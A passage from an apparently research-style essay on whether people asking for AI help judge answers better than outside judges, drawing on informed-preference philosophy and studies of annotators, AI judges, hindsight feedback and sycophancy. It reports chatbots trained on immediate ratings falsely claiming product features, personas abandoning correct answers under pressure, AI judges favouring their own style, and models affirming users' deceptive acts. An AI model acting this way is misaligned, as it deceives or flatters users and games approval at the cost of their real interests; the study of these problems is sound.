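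The evidence is mixed on whether talking to the patient helps surrogates predict better, though it should help a great deal if ignorance is their main problem. The review by Shalowitz and colleagues found no benefit from a single informal conversation. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older couples, notes that earlier discussions seem mainly to make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1997 study in which surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient discuss their values with a researcher. Perhaps conversation helps only if it covers the choice at hand. The lawyer, for example, would learn much more from asking whether the tenant needs anything else from this landlord than from a friendly chat about the tenancy.

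Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) studied projection more directly in *What Motivates Paternalism?*. They let some participants decide which sums of money, paid at different times, other people could choose from. Many participants removed the smaller, earlier payments, even though they could have offered advice instead, and believed they were doing the others a favour. Their interventions looked more like attempts to bring other people's choices into line with their own ideals than attempts to remove temptations they had trouble resisting themselves.

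Labelling is a milder form of influence than taking options away, but the same motive could affect it. An annotator who thinks tenants should stand up to their landlords may choose letter B and believe he has helped the tenant who made the request. More information about her might not change his mind, because he may disapprove of her goal.

AI judges have a bias with a similar effect. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared the scores that a Claude model and a GPT model gave to AI customer-service agents. The Claude judge gave higher scores overall, but the gap between the judges was 0.75 points larger, on a seven-point scale, for agents built on Claude than for the others. This had little effect on the overall ranking of the agents, but it could matter in close comparisons, which presumably make up most of the pairs that a developer needs labels for.

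### Surface features

An outside judge may know what the user wants and still fail to notice whether she got it. In their main experiment, Bodhwani and colleagues used agents that handle requests such as changing a flight booking. AI models played the customers, and an automatic check, based mainly on the resulting database records, established whether each task had succeeded. Three people who did not know the outcomes read 150 of the conversations and rated how satisfying each one was.

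The raters agreed closely with one another, but their satisfaction ratings did not predict whether a conversation had succeeded. Of the 40 conversations they rated as satisfying, 57.5% had failed, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. One conversation that broke off mid-task still scored 4.6 out of 7. The first percentage is rough because it rests on so few conversations, but the raters' scores for clarity, respect and perceived helpfulness did not predict success either.

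AI judges did the same job better when they had better evidence. Bodhwani and colleagues tested two judges on a larger set of conversations, in which 40% of the tasks had failed. When the judge saw only the conversation, 33% of the conversations it approved had failed. When it also saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, that rate fell to 20%. The advantage was smaller on the 150 conversations that the human raters had read, where about half of those the better-informed judges approved had failed.

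This experiment shows that people who read a pleasant conversation learn very little about whether it achieved anything. A real customer might be just as pleased at first, but she would eventually discover that her flight hadn't changed. The experiment had no real customers, so it can't show that outsiders misread anyone's satisfaction.

Some AI judges also reward answers for looking personalized. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary answers with answers tailored to facts about the user. Several AI judges gave higher scores to tailored answers that mentioned those facts openly, with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", while human annotators showed no preference. The models that used such phrases most often in their own answers also rewarded them most. The study tested only five models, but the pattern suggests that an AI judge may score an answer higher partly because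 it resembles what the judge would have written.

The human annotators rated 55% of the tailored answers as no better than the ordinary ones, and all the AI judges were more favourable. The best AI judge's scores had a correlation of only about 0.37 with the human ratings, though the annotators' ratings correlated even less with one another, at about 0.33. When human judges disagree that much about what a third person would like, their ratings don't provide a clear standard for an AI judge.

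### Judges who disagree with themselves

Even a single judge may not rate the same answer the same way twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had rated the same thing more than once in two collections of human feedback. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times on a 100-point scale, giving it 10, 50 and 100. Those scores seem unlikely to reflect any preference about greetings, though a score may also depend on which other replies the person has just seen.

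The second collection contains ratings of how harmful various prompts are. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different words. That gap is extreme, but an annotator's scores for two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points about one time in six.

Such errors don't fully cancel out. More consistent annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of the prompts. The researchers don't claim that the new verdicts would train a better assistant, and consistent annotators can still be wrong. They also couldn't predict from people's backgrounds or attitudes who would be inconsistent, so a developer would struggle to screen out inconsistent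 annotators in advance.

This instability doesn't count specifically against outside judges, because PRISM, the collection with the greeting, consists of ratings that people gave to replies to their own messages. Like Anthropic's crowdworkers, these people asked their questions as part of a paid task, but they were still closer to requesters than a hired annotator who reads somebody else's prompt. An outside judge can't misread a requester's preference between two answers if the requester has no settled preference.

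### The requester as her own answer key

Much of this research treats the person's own label as correct by definition, so that person automatically gets a perfect score and no one else can score higher. Li and colleagues scored annotators against the authors' emotions, Balepur and colleagues scored AI judges against the users' satisfaction, and the medical studies scored surrogates against the patients' choices.

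First-person authority gives us good grounds to treat a person's word as the standard for their feelings and wants. Those grounds are weaker in the medical studies. Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma what she wants, so they ask a conscious patient what she would want, and her answer is partly a forecast. If her daughter disagrees, the daughter may turn out to be right about how her mother would feel.

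The method is circular as a test of answer quality because it treats the requester's own choice as correct. If researchers used the tenant's choice of letter A as the answer key, the lawyer who noticed the deadline and chose B would be marked wrong, while an annotator who merely guessed that she likes a friendly tone would be marked right. A judge with a perfect score would have learned to reproduce her labels, including the one that costs her the deposit. These studies therefore support premise 1 but provide very little evidence about premise 2, the step from knowing the goals to judging the answer.

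The requester's own choices can also vary. Suppose the tenant compared the same two letters again a week later, and that people in her position repeat their first choice only 80% of the time. An outsider who matched her first choice 80% of the time would then predict it as well as her own second choice does. Judged against a standard of 100% agreement, that outsider would seem to miss a fifth of what she wants. Few studies of outside judges report how often requesters repeat their own choices, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement between outsiders and requesters reflects knowledge that only the requester has.

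To find out who judges answers better, researchers need a standard that comes from neither party. Bodhwani and colleagues had one in their check of whether the task succeeded, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues had one in their planted errors. But neither experiment included a requester with a real stake in the answer, so neither could compare her with an outsider. (Experts can certainly see some faults that users miss, which a test of agreement with the user would record as the experts' mistakes.)

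In a direct comparison, the tenant and the lawyer would each choose a letter, and researchers would then establish which letter left her better off. They could find out from the landlord and the law whether she would have got the deposit and the reference, but they would have to ask her how much each was worth to her.

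## What a requester's informed interest is

If the lawyer calls the tenant's choice of letter A a mistake, he needs a standard that depends on what she cares about but still allows that she may choose badly. The standard can't be his own taste, because the letter isn't for him, or her choice itself, because then she could never be wrong.

Philosophers who study well-being have proposed standards of this kind, and one of them applies to an assistant's answers with little change. Answer X serves a person better than answer Y, and is more in her informed interest, if a version of her who was fully informed on the relevant points and reasoning clearly would want her actual self to receive X.

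Without the words "her actual self", the definition would favour answers that suit somebody better informed than the person who has to use them. Suppose one version of a tenant's letter comes with a paragraph that explains the deadline. If the tenant knew the law, she wouldn't need the paragraph, but she would want it for her actual self, who doesn't know the law.

### Brandt and Railton

Richard Brandt developed an influential version of the idea in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). As Loeb (1995) summarises it, Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". In this process, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, the person brings the relevant facts vividly and repeatedly to mind and sees which of her desires remain. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, recounts Brandt's example of a Harvard professor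 weighing a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt advises him to ask whether he would prefer the new job after going through the process.

In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton argued that a person's good is what he would want himself to want or pursue if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. This separates the self who knows the facts from the self who has to live with the choice. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, calls such theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts because the informed self in effect advises the actual one.

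The definition of informed interest takes this structure from Railton but requires much less information. Philosophers have never agreed on how much to require. Murphy (1999) points out that Railton and the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick appeal to full or perfect information, while Brandt includes only established facts.

### Approval, stated preference and objective goods

The tenant's informed interest can differ from her approval, which is how pleased she is with the letter when she rates it. It can also differ from her stated preference, which is the letter she says she wants given what she currently believes. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives two examples of people whose desires differ from what would benefit them. A woman desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible. Another person would love pineapple but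 has never tasted it and doesn't want to.

On some theories, goods such as health, education and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, calls these objective list theories. Imagine a student who asks an assistant to write her essay. A teacher may think that she would be better off learning to write it herself. If the student understands what she would miss and still wants the finished essay, then the finished essay is in her informed interest, even if the teacher is right about education. (The school may have its own reasons to object.)

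Several critics whom Fumagalli discusses hold that wanting something never makes it good for a person, however well informed she is. Some of them still accept that preferences are good evidence of what benefits people who seek their own benefit and judge it well. A developer could therefore use informed interest without deciding whether it constitutes well-being or is only a good guide to it. But the difference matters to the requester, because if her fully informed preference were only evidence of some independent good, someone who saw that good more clearly could still correct her.

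### Why informed wants should count

David Enoch argues this point in "Why Idealize?" (2005), which Sobel sets out to answer. Enoch compares desires to a watch. Replacing a watch's flat battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If it did, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, Enoch sees no reason to improve her information first. He suspects that philosophers who add this step are adjusting the theory to get answers they already believe. The lawyer would be doing the same if he wanted to inform the tenant only because he had already decided that she should recover her deposit.

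Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something is, in a sense, not a desire for that thing as it is. A person needs accurate information to find out whether she wants the real thing, and nobody has to know in advance what she will decide. He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The tester has her clear her palate between flavours and varies the order, so that the toothpaste she used earlier doesn't spoil the first one. The tester can choose these precautions without knowing which flavour she will prefer.

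This seems right, and it applies even more easily to the deposit letters. The tenant wants a letter mainly as a means to something else, so to be informed she only has to learn which letter leads to what she already cares about.

Railton himself insisted that a person's good must engage her in some way and not be alien to her. Rosati argues that full-information theories fail this requirement. Norlin (1995), in a review of her paper, gives the example of a person who freely points out her friends' faults. To understand fully how this feels to her friends, her informed self would need an empathy that she lacks. The actual person may then have no reason to care what the empathetic version of her wants, just as someone who hates chocolate need not order what a chocolate-loving version of herself would choose.

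Sobel doesn't think a good is alien to a person merely because she doesn't want it yet. If she would like butter pecan ice cream once she tried it, the flavour already suits her. But this reply is more convincing about ice cream than about empathy. Suppose the blunt friend asks an assistant how to tell somebody that his novel is bad. She might want a gentler message if she knew that he was about to give up writing, because that fact could matter to her given the concerns she already has. If she would want the gentler message only after becoming a kinder person, it is doubtful that the message serves her informed interest as she is now.

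*Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer 2011) adds a useful restriction to Railton's theory. The informed self can judge it rational for the actual person to want something only if there is some particular way the actual person could rationally come to want it. Telling the tenant about the deadline easily meets this condition.

### How much anyone can know

Before he defended informed desires against Enoch, Sobel made one of the best-known objections to them. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), he argued that the approach was unworkable because a person comparing all the lives open to her would need to know what each would be like from the inside. But experience changes people, so someone who has already had many first kisses can't find out what another would have been like for a person who had never kissed anyone.

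The writer Gwern reconstructs the argument in *Against utilitarianism*. If the informed self lived the possible lives one after another, she would carry memories of earlier lives into later ones. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she might judge the same life differently at different times. A reader commenting on the post suggests that when equally informed versions of a person would recommend different lives, neither life is better for her. That is plausible, but the theory then gives no ranking in some cases where people most want one.

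Rosati has a related objection. A person choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined insensitivity is also choosing which capacities to develop. To fully appreciate both lives, an advisor would have to change her personality so completely that, in Rosati's view, she would have no stable character from which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an advisor is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. He also notes that her arguments apply only to theories that require complete information, and that she might accept a theory that required only what a person is capable of knowing. Murphy similarly suggests that a more modest requirement might escape these criticisms.

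To have an informed interest in a single answer, a requester usually needs only a few relevant facts. The tenant can compare two letters without living two lives, and learning about a deadline won't change her character. Fumagalli, who defends informed preferences but rejects the demand for complete information, allows the amount required to vary with the person and the choice. The narrow version therefore avoids most of the problems about first kisses and changed personalities. Those problems remain when people ask an assistant whether to have a child or leave a marriage, because no short list of facts could tell them what those lives would be like.

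The narrow version also requires someone to decide which facts are relevant. A fact is relevant if it could change which answer the tenant would want, given what she cares about. This test depends on her concerns, not the lawyer's, but nobody can be sure they have found every fact that meets it. Partial information can make her choice worse. She may switch to the threatening letter when she hears about the deadline, then switch back when she learns that this landlord refuses references to anyone who mentions court. An adviser who told her only about the deadline would have moved her away from the letter she would choose if she knew both facts.

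Another difficulty, which Velleman raises against Brandt, is that the same facts can be presented in different ways, and the presentation can affect what a person wants. "Letter A gives up three months' rent" and "letter A gives up a claim you might not win anyway" could both be true, but the tenant may react to them differently. Brandt's requirement that the facts be vivid doesn't determine which of the two to make vivid. Limiting the facts to one request doesn't solve this problem, but it makes the problem easier to check for. An adviser can explain the deadline in both ways and see whether the tenant's answer changes. If it does, her informed interest may be unsettled.

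### Mistakes without a hidden chooser

Economists met the same problem when they found that people make conflicting choices depending on circumstances that shouldn't matter. Thoma (2020) describes the difficulty this poses for the anti-paternalist ideal in welfare economics, which is to measure people's welfare by their own choices rather than by economists' views.

In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a solution that relies on choices as far as possible. They set aside "ancillary conditions", their term for features of the situation that may affect a choice but have no bearing on welfare, such as which letter appears on the left of the screen. In their framework, as Fumagalli explains, one option is unambiguously better than another if people never choose the second when the first is available. If the tenant picks whichever letter is on the left, her choices don't rank the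 two letters.

In later work Bernheim also defines a choice as a mistake if the person described her options to herself in a way that conflicts with the information available to her, and would have chosen something else if she had described them correctly. The tenant who thinks letter A leaves her claim intact has probably made this mistake, although it's debatable whether a legal rule she has never heard of counts as information available to her. Bernheim also suggests checking whether people understand a choice by asking factual questions with verifiable answers. Someone could ask the tenant how long she has to make a formal demand. A wrong answer would show that she misunderstands her options, and the lawyer could tell this without having a view on how much she should care about the money.

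Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler defend policies that steer people towards better choices while leaving them free to choose. In *Nudge* (2008), they say the aim is to make people better off "as judged by themselves". The tenant might judge the letters differently today, after hearing about the deadline, and in six months, so this may be a weaker safeguard against imposed tastes than it sounds. In a 2003 paper that Fumagalli quotes, Sunstein and Thaler refer to what people would choose with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, which no actual tenant has ever had.

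Some economists try to reconstruct people's preferences by treating departures from standard rational choice as mistakes and working out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this approach implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no good psychological basis for assuming that such an agent exists and has consistent preferences.

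Suppose a diner always takes the dessert nearest the front of the counter, even when she knows everything about both the cake and the fruit. She has made no error that could be corrected to reveal her true preference, and she may have no fixed preference. A tenant with no settled view of how much the reference is worth might be in the same position.

Fumagalli replies that a theory of informed preferences doesn't need an inner agent. It sets conditions that preferences have to meet, such as accurate information and consistency, but doesn't require them to come from any particular mental process. *The Econ within or the Econ above* similarly argues for judging how a person's preferences fit together rather than how they were formed. Fumagalli also cites experiments in which people were willing to revise their choices once they noticed an inconsistency, so consistency was at least partly their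 own standard.

Sugden's objection is strongest when an economist decides what somebody would have wanted without asking them. It is much weaker when the person can hear the missing fact and choose again. The tenant then gives the informed verdict herself, so nobody has to guess what a hidden version of her would say. If her choice still depends on the order in which she reads the letters, we should conclude that she has no informed preference between them.

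### Telling her the missing fact

When the requester and an outside judge disagree, a practical test is to tell the requester the fact she seems to be missing and ask her again. If the fact changes her verdict, her original verdict was a mistake by her own standards. If her verdict stands and they now agree on the facts, they disagree about goals. The verdict she gives after hearing such facts is a briefed label.

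The tenant could respond to news of the deadline in several ways:

| The tenant's response | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| She switches to B because she can't afford to lose the deposit. | Her choice of A was a mistake. |
| She keeps A because the new flat is worth more to her than the money. | She and the lawyer put different weights on her goals, and hers are the ones that count for her informed interest. |
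| She keeps A because she is sure that the landlord will pay anyway. | They still disagree about a fact. Someone should check it and ask her again. |
| She rejects both and asks for a polite formal demand. | Neither letter is what she wants, and a choice between the two could not have revealed this. |

The lawyer should take the test too. If he switches to A after hearing about the reference, his original label was mistaken. Giving new information only to the tenant would mean assuming that she is always the one missing facts.

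The test can fail even when the fact is true and relevant. The tenant may not understand the fact, which a factual question could reveal, or she may not believe it. She may also defer because the speaker is a lawyer. It would help if a neutral source gave her the same information without saying which letter the lawyer preferred.

People also change their minds for no particular reason, so not every change of verdict after learning a new fact is due to that fact. Suppose 100 tenants who chose A hear about the deadline, and 60 of them switch to B. In a comparison group of 100 who hear something irrelevant, 20 switch. The deadline then accounts for a net shift of about 40 tenants. A developer can use this comparison to estimate how often a kind of label is mistaken, but not to identify which tenants would have switched anyway. Even when a particular label is clearly a mistake, that doesn't settle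 whether anyone else may overrule it.

### Judging advice after the outcome

Sometimes the missing fact is about the future, so nobody can supply it when the requester rates the answer. A hindsight label is a rating that she or a stand-in gives once the consequences of following the answer are known or simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training on hindsight labels produces better advice than training on immediate reactions.

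They reason that an immediate rating depends partly on what the user expects to happen, and the assistant can influence her expectations. It can earn a high rating by giving good advice or by making bad advice sound good. If she rates the advice after seeing the outcome, false promises are much less effective at raising the rating. A second AI model can simulate the outcome without relying on the assistant's claims. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, the assistant can't improve its score by making the user too optimistic.

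Most of the experiments involved an imaginary shop. A customer needed a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and preferred the cheapest one that had it. The chatbot knew the features of three products, but the customer had to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's decision with a measure they call true utility:

- 0 if the customer bought nothing;
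- −1 if the product lacked the required feature;
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid.

In one example, two televisions with 8K resolution cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the cheaper one would score 1, and buying the more expensive one would score 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77.

A large language model played the customers and compared pairs of chatbot conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each type of task. In one condition the simulated customer judged the conversations immediately, and in the other it first learned how the purchase had turned out. With immediate feedback, a small model, Llama-2-7B, learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but its true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41 and true utility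 rose to 0.18.

Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a slightly larger model, Llama-3-8B, on 200 people recruited online. Each participant received a shopping task, consulted one version of the chatbot, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

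| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who saw only the first ratings would have thought the two chatbots were about equally good, but the ratings after the outcome were more than a point apart. This is close to the correction test, because the same people gave a verdict, learned a relevant fact and then gave a second verdict. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, people's first ratings did not correlate significantly with how well those people had done.

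The experiment is strong evidence that immediate approval can be a poor guide to informed interest when an assistant has learned to seek approval, but weaker evidence about how large the problem is in ordinary use. Both assistants were far smaller than the models behind current commercial products, and the training labels came from simulated customers. Liang and colleagues checked the simulated preferences against those of human participants in only ten scenarios, though they matched the majority's in all ten.

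The researchers also assigned the participants' goals. A person told to find an 8K television has no private context and no competing interests to weigh, such as a reference against a deposit, so a simple formula can score her decision. The formula still contains a value judgment, because it counts the harm of buying the wrong television as equal to the benefit of buying the best one.

Hindsight can leave out important facts too. Liang and colleagues report a case in which a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained with hindsight told the customer that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which had the right racks, so learning how the purchase turned out would not have revealed the chatbot's error. Similarly, a tenant who sent letter A and got a good reference but no deposit could easily blame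 the landlord and never learn that the letter had missed a deadline.

Luck can also affect what the requester regrets. The tenant might lose her reference over letter B only because it arrived on a day when the landlord was already angry. She would then regret sending it, even if it was the better choice given everything anyone could have known beforehand. Averaging over many simulated outcomes would reduce the effect of luck if the simulated odds were realistic. Liang and colleagues also showed the simulated customer full information about all the products, which further improved the results. They could do this because the shop had a complete list of features and prices, but nobody can look up how the landlord would have responded to the other letter.

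## What requesters miss in the answers they receive

Premise 2, that the person who knows the goals best is also the best judge of which answer serves them, has many everyday exceptions. A driver knows better than anyone that she wants her car to stop rattling, but she relies on a mechanic to tell her whether it needs a new bearing or a tighter bolt. Even if the rattle stops, she may never find out whether she paid for more work than the car needed.

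### Qualities that users can't check

Economists say that such a repair has a credence quality, meaning one that the user of a good can't check even after using it. Darby and Karni (1973) introduced the idea in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*. As Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, it extended an older classification by the economist Phillip Nelson. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before they pay, and they learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, by consuming them. With credence goods, as Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006) observe in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, customers still worry after they have paid the bill, because the expert may have charged for work that he didn't do or that they didn't need.

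An assistant's answer can have qualities of all three kinds:

| Kind of quality | When the user can check it | Example from the tenant's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Before using the answer | Whether the letter is polite and spells the landlord's name correctly |
| Experience | After using it | Whether the landlord replies, and how |
| Credence | Perhaps never | Whether a milder letter would have recovered just as much money |

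The tenant labels the letters before she sends either, so she can see only the search qualities and has to guess at the rest. Her guess has some value, since a polite letter is probably less likely to annoy the landlord, but she can't learn anything about the deadline from the letter's politeness.

Training can make answers worse on a quality that users can't see. Suppose two answers to a question about a medicine differ only in that one includes a warning, and users can't tell that the warning matters. If they had no other reason to choose, they would pick each answer half the time, and the reward model would learn nothing about warnings. But the warning makes the answer longer and more alarming, so suppose 55% of users pick the answer without it. Under the formula that links scores to choices, the reward model will score that answer higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points. Training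 will then favour leaving such warnings out, because users notice the added length and alarm but not the benefit. Economists who study credence goods mostly worry about sellers who cheat on purpose, but training can have this effect without anyone intending it.

A requester who knows her own goals perfectly well can still choose the worse answer, for at least six reasons. In the tenant's case:

- She can't check a fact or a risk. She has no idea that there is a deadline.
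- She overlooks a harm that a trained reader would notice. Perhaps letter A apologises for "the state of the kitchen", which a lawyer would read as an admission.
- She wants to be right, so she likes a letter that puts all the blame on the landlord.
- She has heard that the assistant is brilliant at law, and judges the letter by its reputation.
- She enjoys the letter now and will regret it later, as people often do with angry messages.
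- She never sees the better option, which is a polite formal demand.

Experiments are needed to find out how often people make these errors, but some that seem to show an error turn out to show something else.

### Flawed advice that people felt able to follow

Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, tested chatbots on questions where a bad answer could be dangerous. The questions came from people whose partners used phones, accounts or tracking devices to spy on or control them, or from research about such people. Two researchers assessed answers from two general models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and from two chatbots built for survivors of partner abuse. They judged 81% of the answers ineffective, inaccurate or incomplete, and found 60% left out an important safety warning.

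Some of the bad advice sounds sensible. In 16 cases of online harassment, including one in which an ex had posted a pornographic video of the person asking, the chatbots told people to change all their passwords. They also recommended securing the home Wi-Fi against an abuser who lived there and probably already had access to the devices or passwords.

The researchers then showed answers from the same chatbots to 114 people who had experienced this kind of abuse. Each participant read five questions, each with an answer, and rated how confident they would be in following the advice and how difficult it would be to follow. Even for the lowest-rated chatbot, 72% of the confidence ratings were "somewhat confident" or better. Answers that the experts considered perfect got no significantly better ratings than flawed ones.

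This is weaker evidence than it looks that people fail to see what experts see. The comparison included only 22 perfect answers, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The participants were also judging answers to other people's questions. And Prakash and colleagues asked whether people could follow the advice, not whether it would work. Someone who says she could easily change her passwords is probably right, even though changing them would do nothing about the video. A developer would be mistaken to treat her rating as a sign that the advice was good.

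The participants did notice some serious problems. Their comments raised the fear of provoking the abuser 72 times. One participant explained that getting a separate phone plan would be hard because their spouse paid the bills, and that asking for one could start an argument about why they wanted it. The experts had independently listed escalation as a risk that answers should warn about, but they couldn't have known that this participant's spouse paid the bills.

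### Accuracy that doesn't win approval

People say they want AI systems to tell the truth. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value. If premise 2 were right, we would expect people who want the truth to rate a truthful assistant higher.

Naveed and Fain tested something close to this by giving GPT-5.4-mini three different sets of standing instructions. An "objective" persona had to put accuracy ahead of agreement while staying respectful. A "soft-sycophantic" persona had to be supportive and criticise only gently, and a "hard-sycophantic" one had to agree with the user even if that meant getting the facts wrong. The baseline had no such instructions.

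On ordinary test questions, all four got 53% or 54% right, so the instructions hardly affected accuracy. The researchers then used a test in which a simulated user repeatedly pushes for a wrong answer. Separately, 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the personas and rated it on five-point scales.

| Persona | Correct answers after pressure | Satisfaction compared with the objective persona |
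|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | (reference) |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 0.64 points higher |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 points higher |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 points higher |

A developer who trained on these satisfaction ratings would favor less the persona that best defended correct answers. The developer would also have no clear reason to prefer the baseline to a persona that gave up nearly all of its correct answers, because the ratings for the two did not differ significantly.

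But the participants never saw the errors in the middle column, so they couldn't have overlooked them. They discussed whether social media companies should moderate more strictly, whether a four-day week should be standard and whether governments should ban single-use plastics, and none of these questions has an agreed answer. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that they measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so they can't tell whether anyone shown a less accurate answer would prefer it.

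The ratings also don't separate reactions to disagreement from reactions to tone. Participants rated the objective persona 0.7 to 0.8 points lower on respect, a larger gap than in satisfaction. If it came across as cold, users were entitled to mark it down, and a developer could perhaps make it warmer without making it less accurate. Participants also became less confident in their opinion after 14% of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 4% for the baseline, though the evidence for a difference across all four personas is borderline. People are unlikely to be grateful for losing some confidence about a contested question, even though it may be good for them.

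Another 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after getting feedback from one of the personas. The emails improved by 0.24 to 0.34 points on a five-point scale, as scored by an AI grader that wasn't told which persona had given the feedback. The final versions were about equally good whichever persona had helped, so the flattering personas did no detectable harm.

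Naveed and Fain suggest that the emails may have been too easy to reveal a difference. The scoring guide also came from TOEFL, a test of English, so a well-written complaint to a property manager that missed a legal deadline would lose few marks, if any. The result is still a useful check on the case against requesters. Most adults can tell whether an email about headphones is clear and polite, and an assistant that flatters users may do them little harm when they can see most of what matters.

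### Agreement that sounds like support

A user may also read a whole answer and still miss what is wrong with it. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied this in emotional support in *What Users Cannot See*. They took about 3,000 Reddit posts by people venting or asking for advice and had a GPT-5.6 model answer each post once without a persona, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist.

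The researchers distinguished between soothing, reframing and endorsing. Suppose a woman writes that her sister skipped her birthday out of spite. "That must have hurt" soothes her, "Could she have had another reason?" reframes the event, and "She clearly doesn't respect you" endorses her explanation. Both personas soothed more than the plain model. The therapist persona also reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend persona did the reverse. A reply that endorses a distressing interpretation may make it harder to let go of.

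Two clinically trained annotators, two AI judges and 94 members of the public looked for these behaviours. Each member of the public read one post with its three replies. When both experts agreed that a reply contained a particular kind of endorsement, a majority of the lay raters spotted it in only 18 of 30 cases (60%). When both experts agreed that it was absent, the lay raters wrongly reported it 14% of the time. The lay raters found the replies almost equally helpful, rating the plain model 2.73 out of 4, the friend 2.87 and the therapist 2.78.

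The AI judges came fairly close to the experts' average rating for endorsement, with kappas of 0.63 and 0.65. But the experts agreed only modestly with each other, with a kappa of 0.40. The average lay rating agreed with the average expert rating about as well, at 0.41, although averaging several raters tends to improve agreement. The 60% figure also has a wide margin of error, from 42% to 75%. So endorsement is hard for anyone to recognise, and this study measures only roughly the advantage that trained readers have over lay readers.

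The lay raters were also outsiders, since they hadn't written the posts. The woman whose sister skipped the birthday might judge a reply less well than they did, because she is upset and wants somebody to agree with her. She might also judge it better, because she has known her sister all her life and may have good grounds for thinking it was spite. Chi and colleagues accept that endorsing a user's view can be right when someone has treated the user unfairly. A clinician who reads only the post can recognise that a reply endorses the user's view, but often can't tell whether the endorsement is deserved.

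Chi and colleagues measured the content of the replies but not its effect on readers. Their results therefore give good reason to think that helpfulness ratings don't register endorsement, but they don't show how much harm the endorsement does.

### The wish to be right

People who ask about a quarrel often hope to hear that they were in the right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal behaviour. The Decoder reports that one person asked whether it was all right to hang their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply on Reddit was that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and called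 the lack of bins unfortunate.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. After a single exchange with a sycophantic AI, people were less willing to take responsibility for their part in a conflict and to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers as better than those of a less sycophantic AI, according to the preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They also trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

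Being less willing to apologise is sometimes reasonable, because some people are in the right and some friendships aren't worth saving. The better evidence of an error is that the sycophantic answers in the preprint were less likely to mention the other person or consider their side. Someone who wants to keep a friend but hasn't considered why the friend is angry is missing a fact that matters by her own standards. The researchers could have tested this by telling participants the other side and asking them to rate the answer again.

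*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment in which 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one that offered several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, those who had used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had used the neutral one, and they were no less able to see the other point of view. Cheng and colleagues may therefore have measured the benefit of an AI that challenges people as well as the harm of one that agrees with them. Either way, Cheng and colleagues' participants gave the higher ratings to answers that said less about the other person, and a reader can hardly mark an answer down for omitting a consideration that hasn't occurred to her.

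### What users expected

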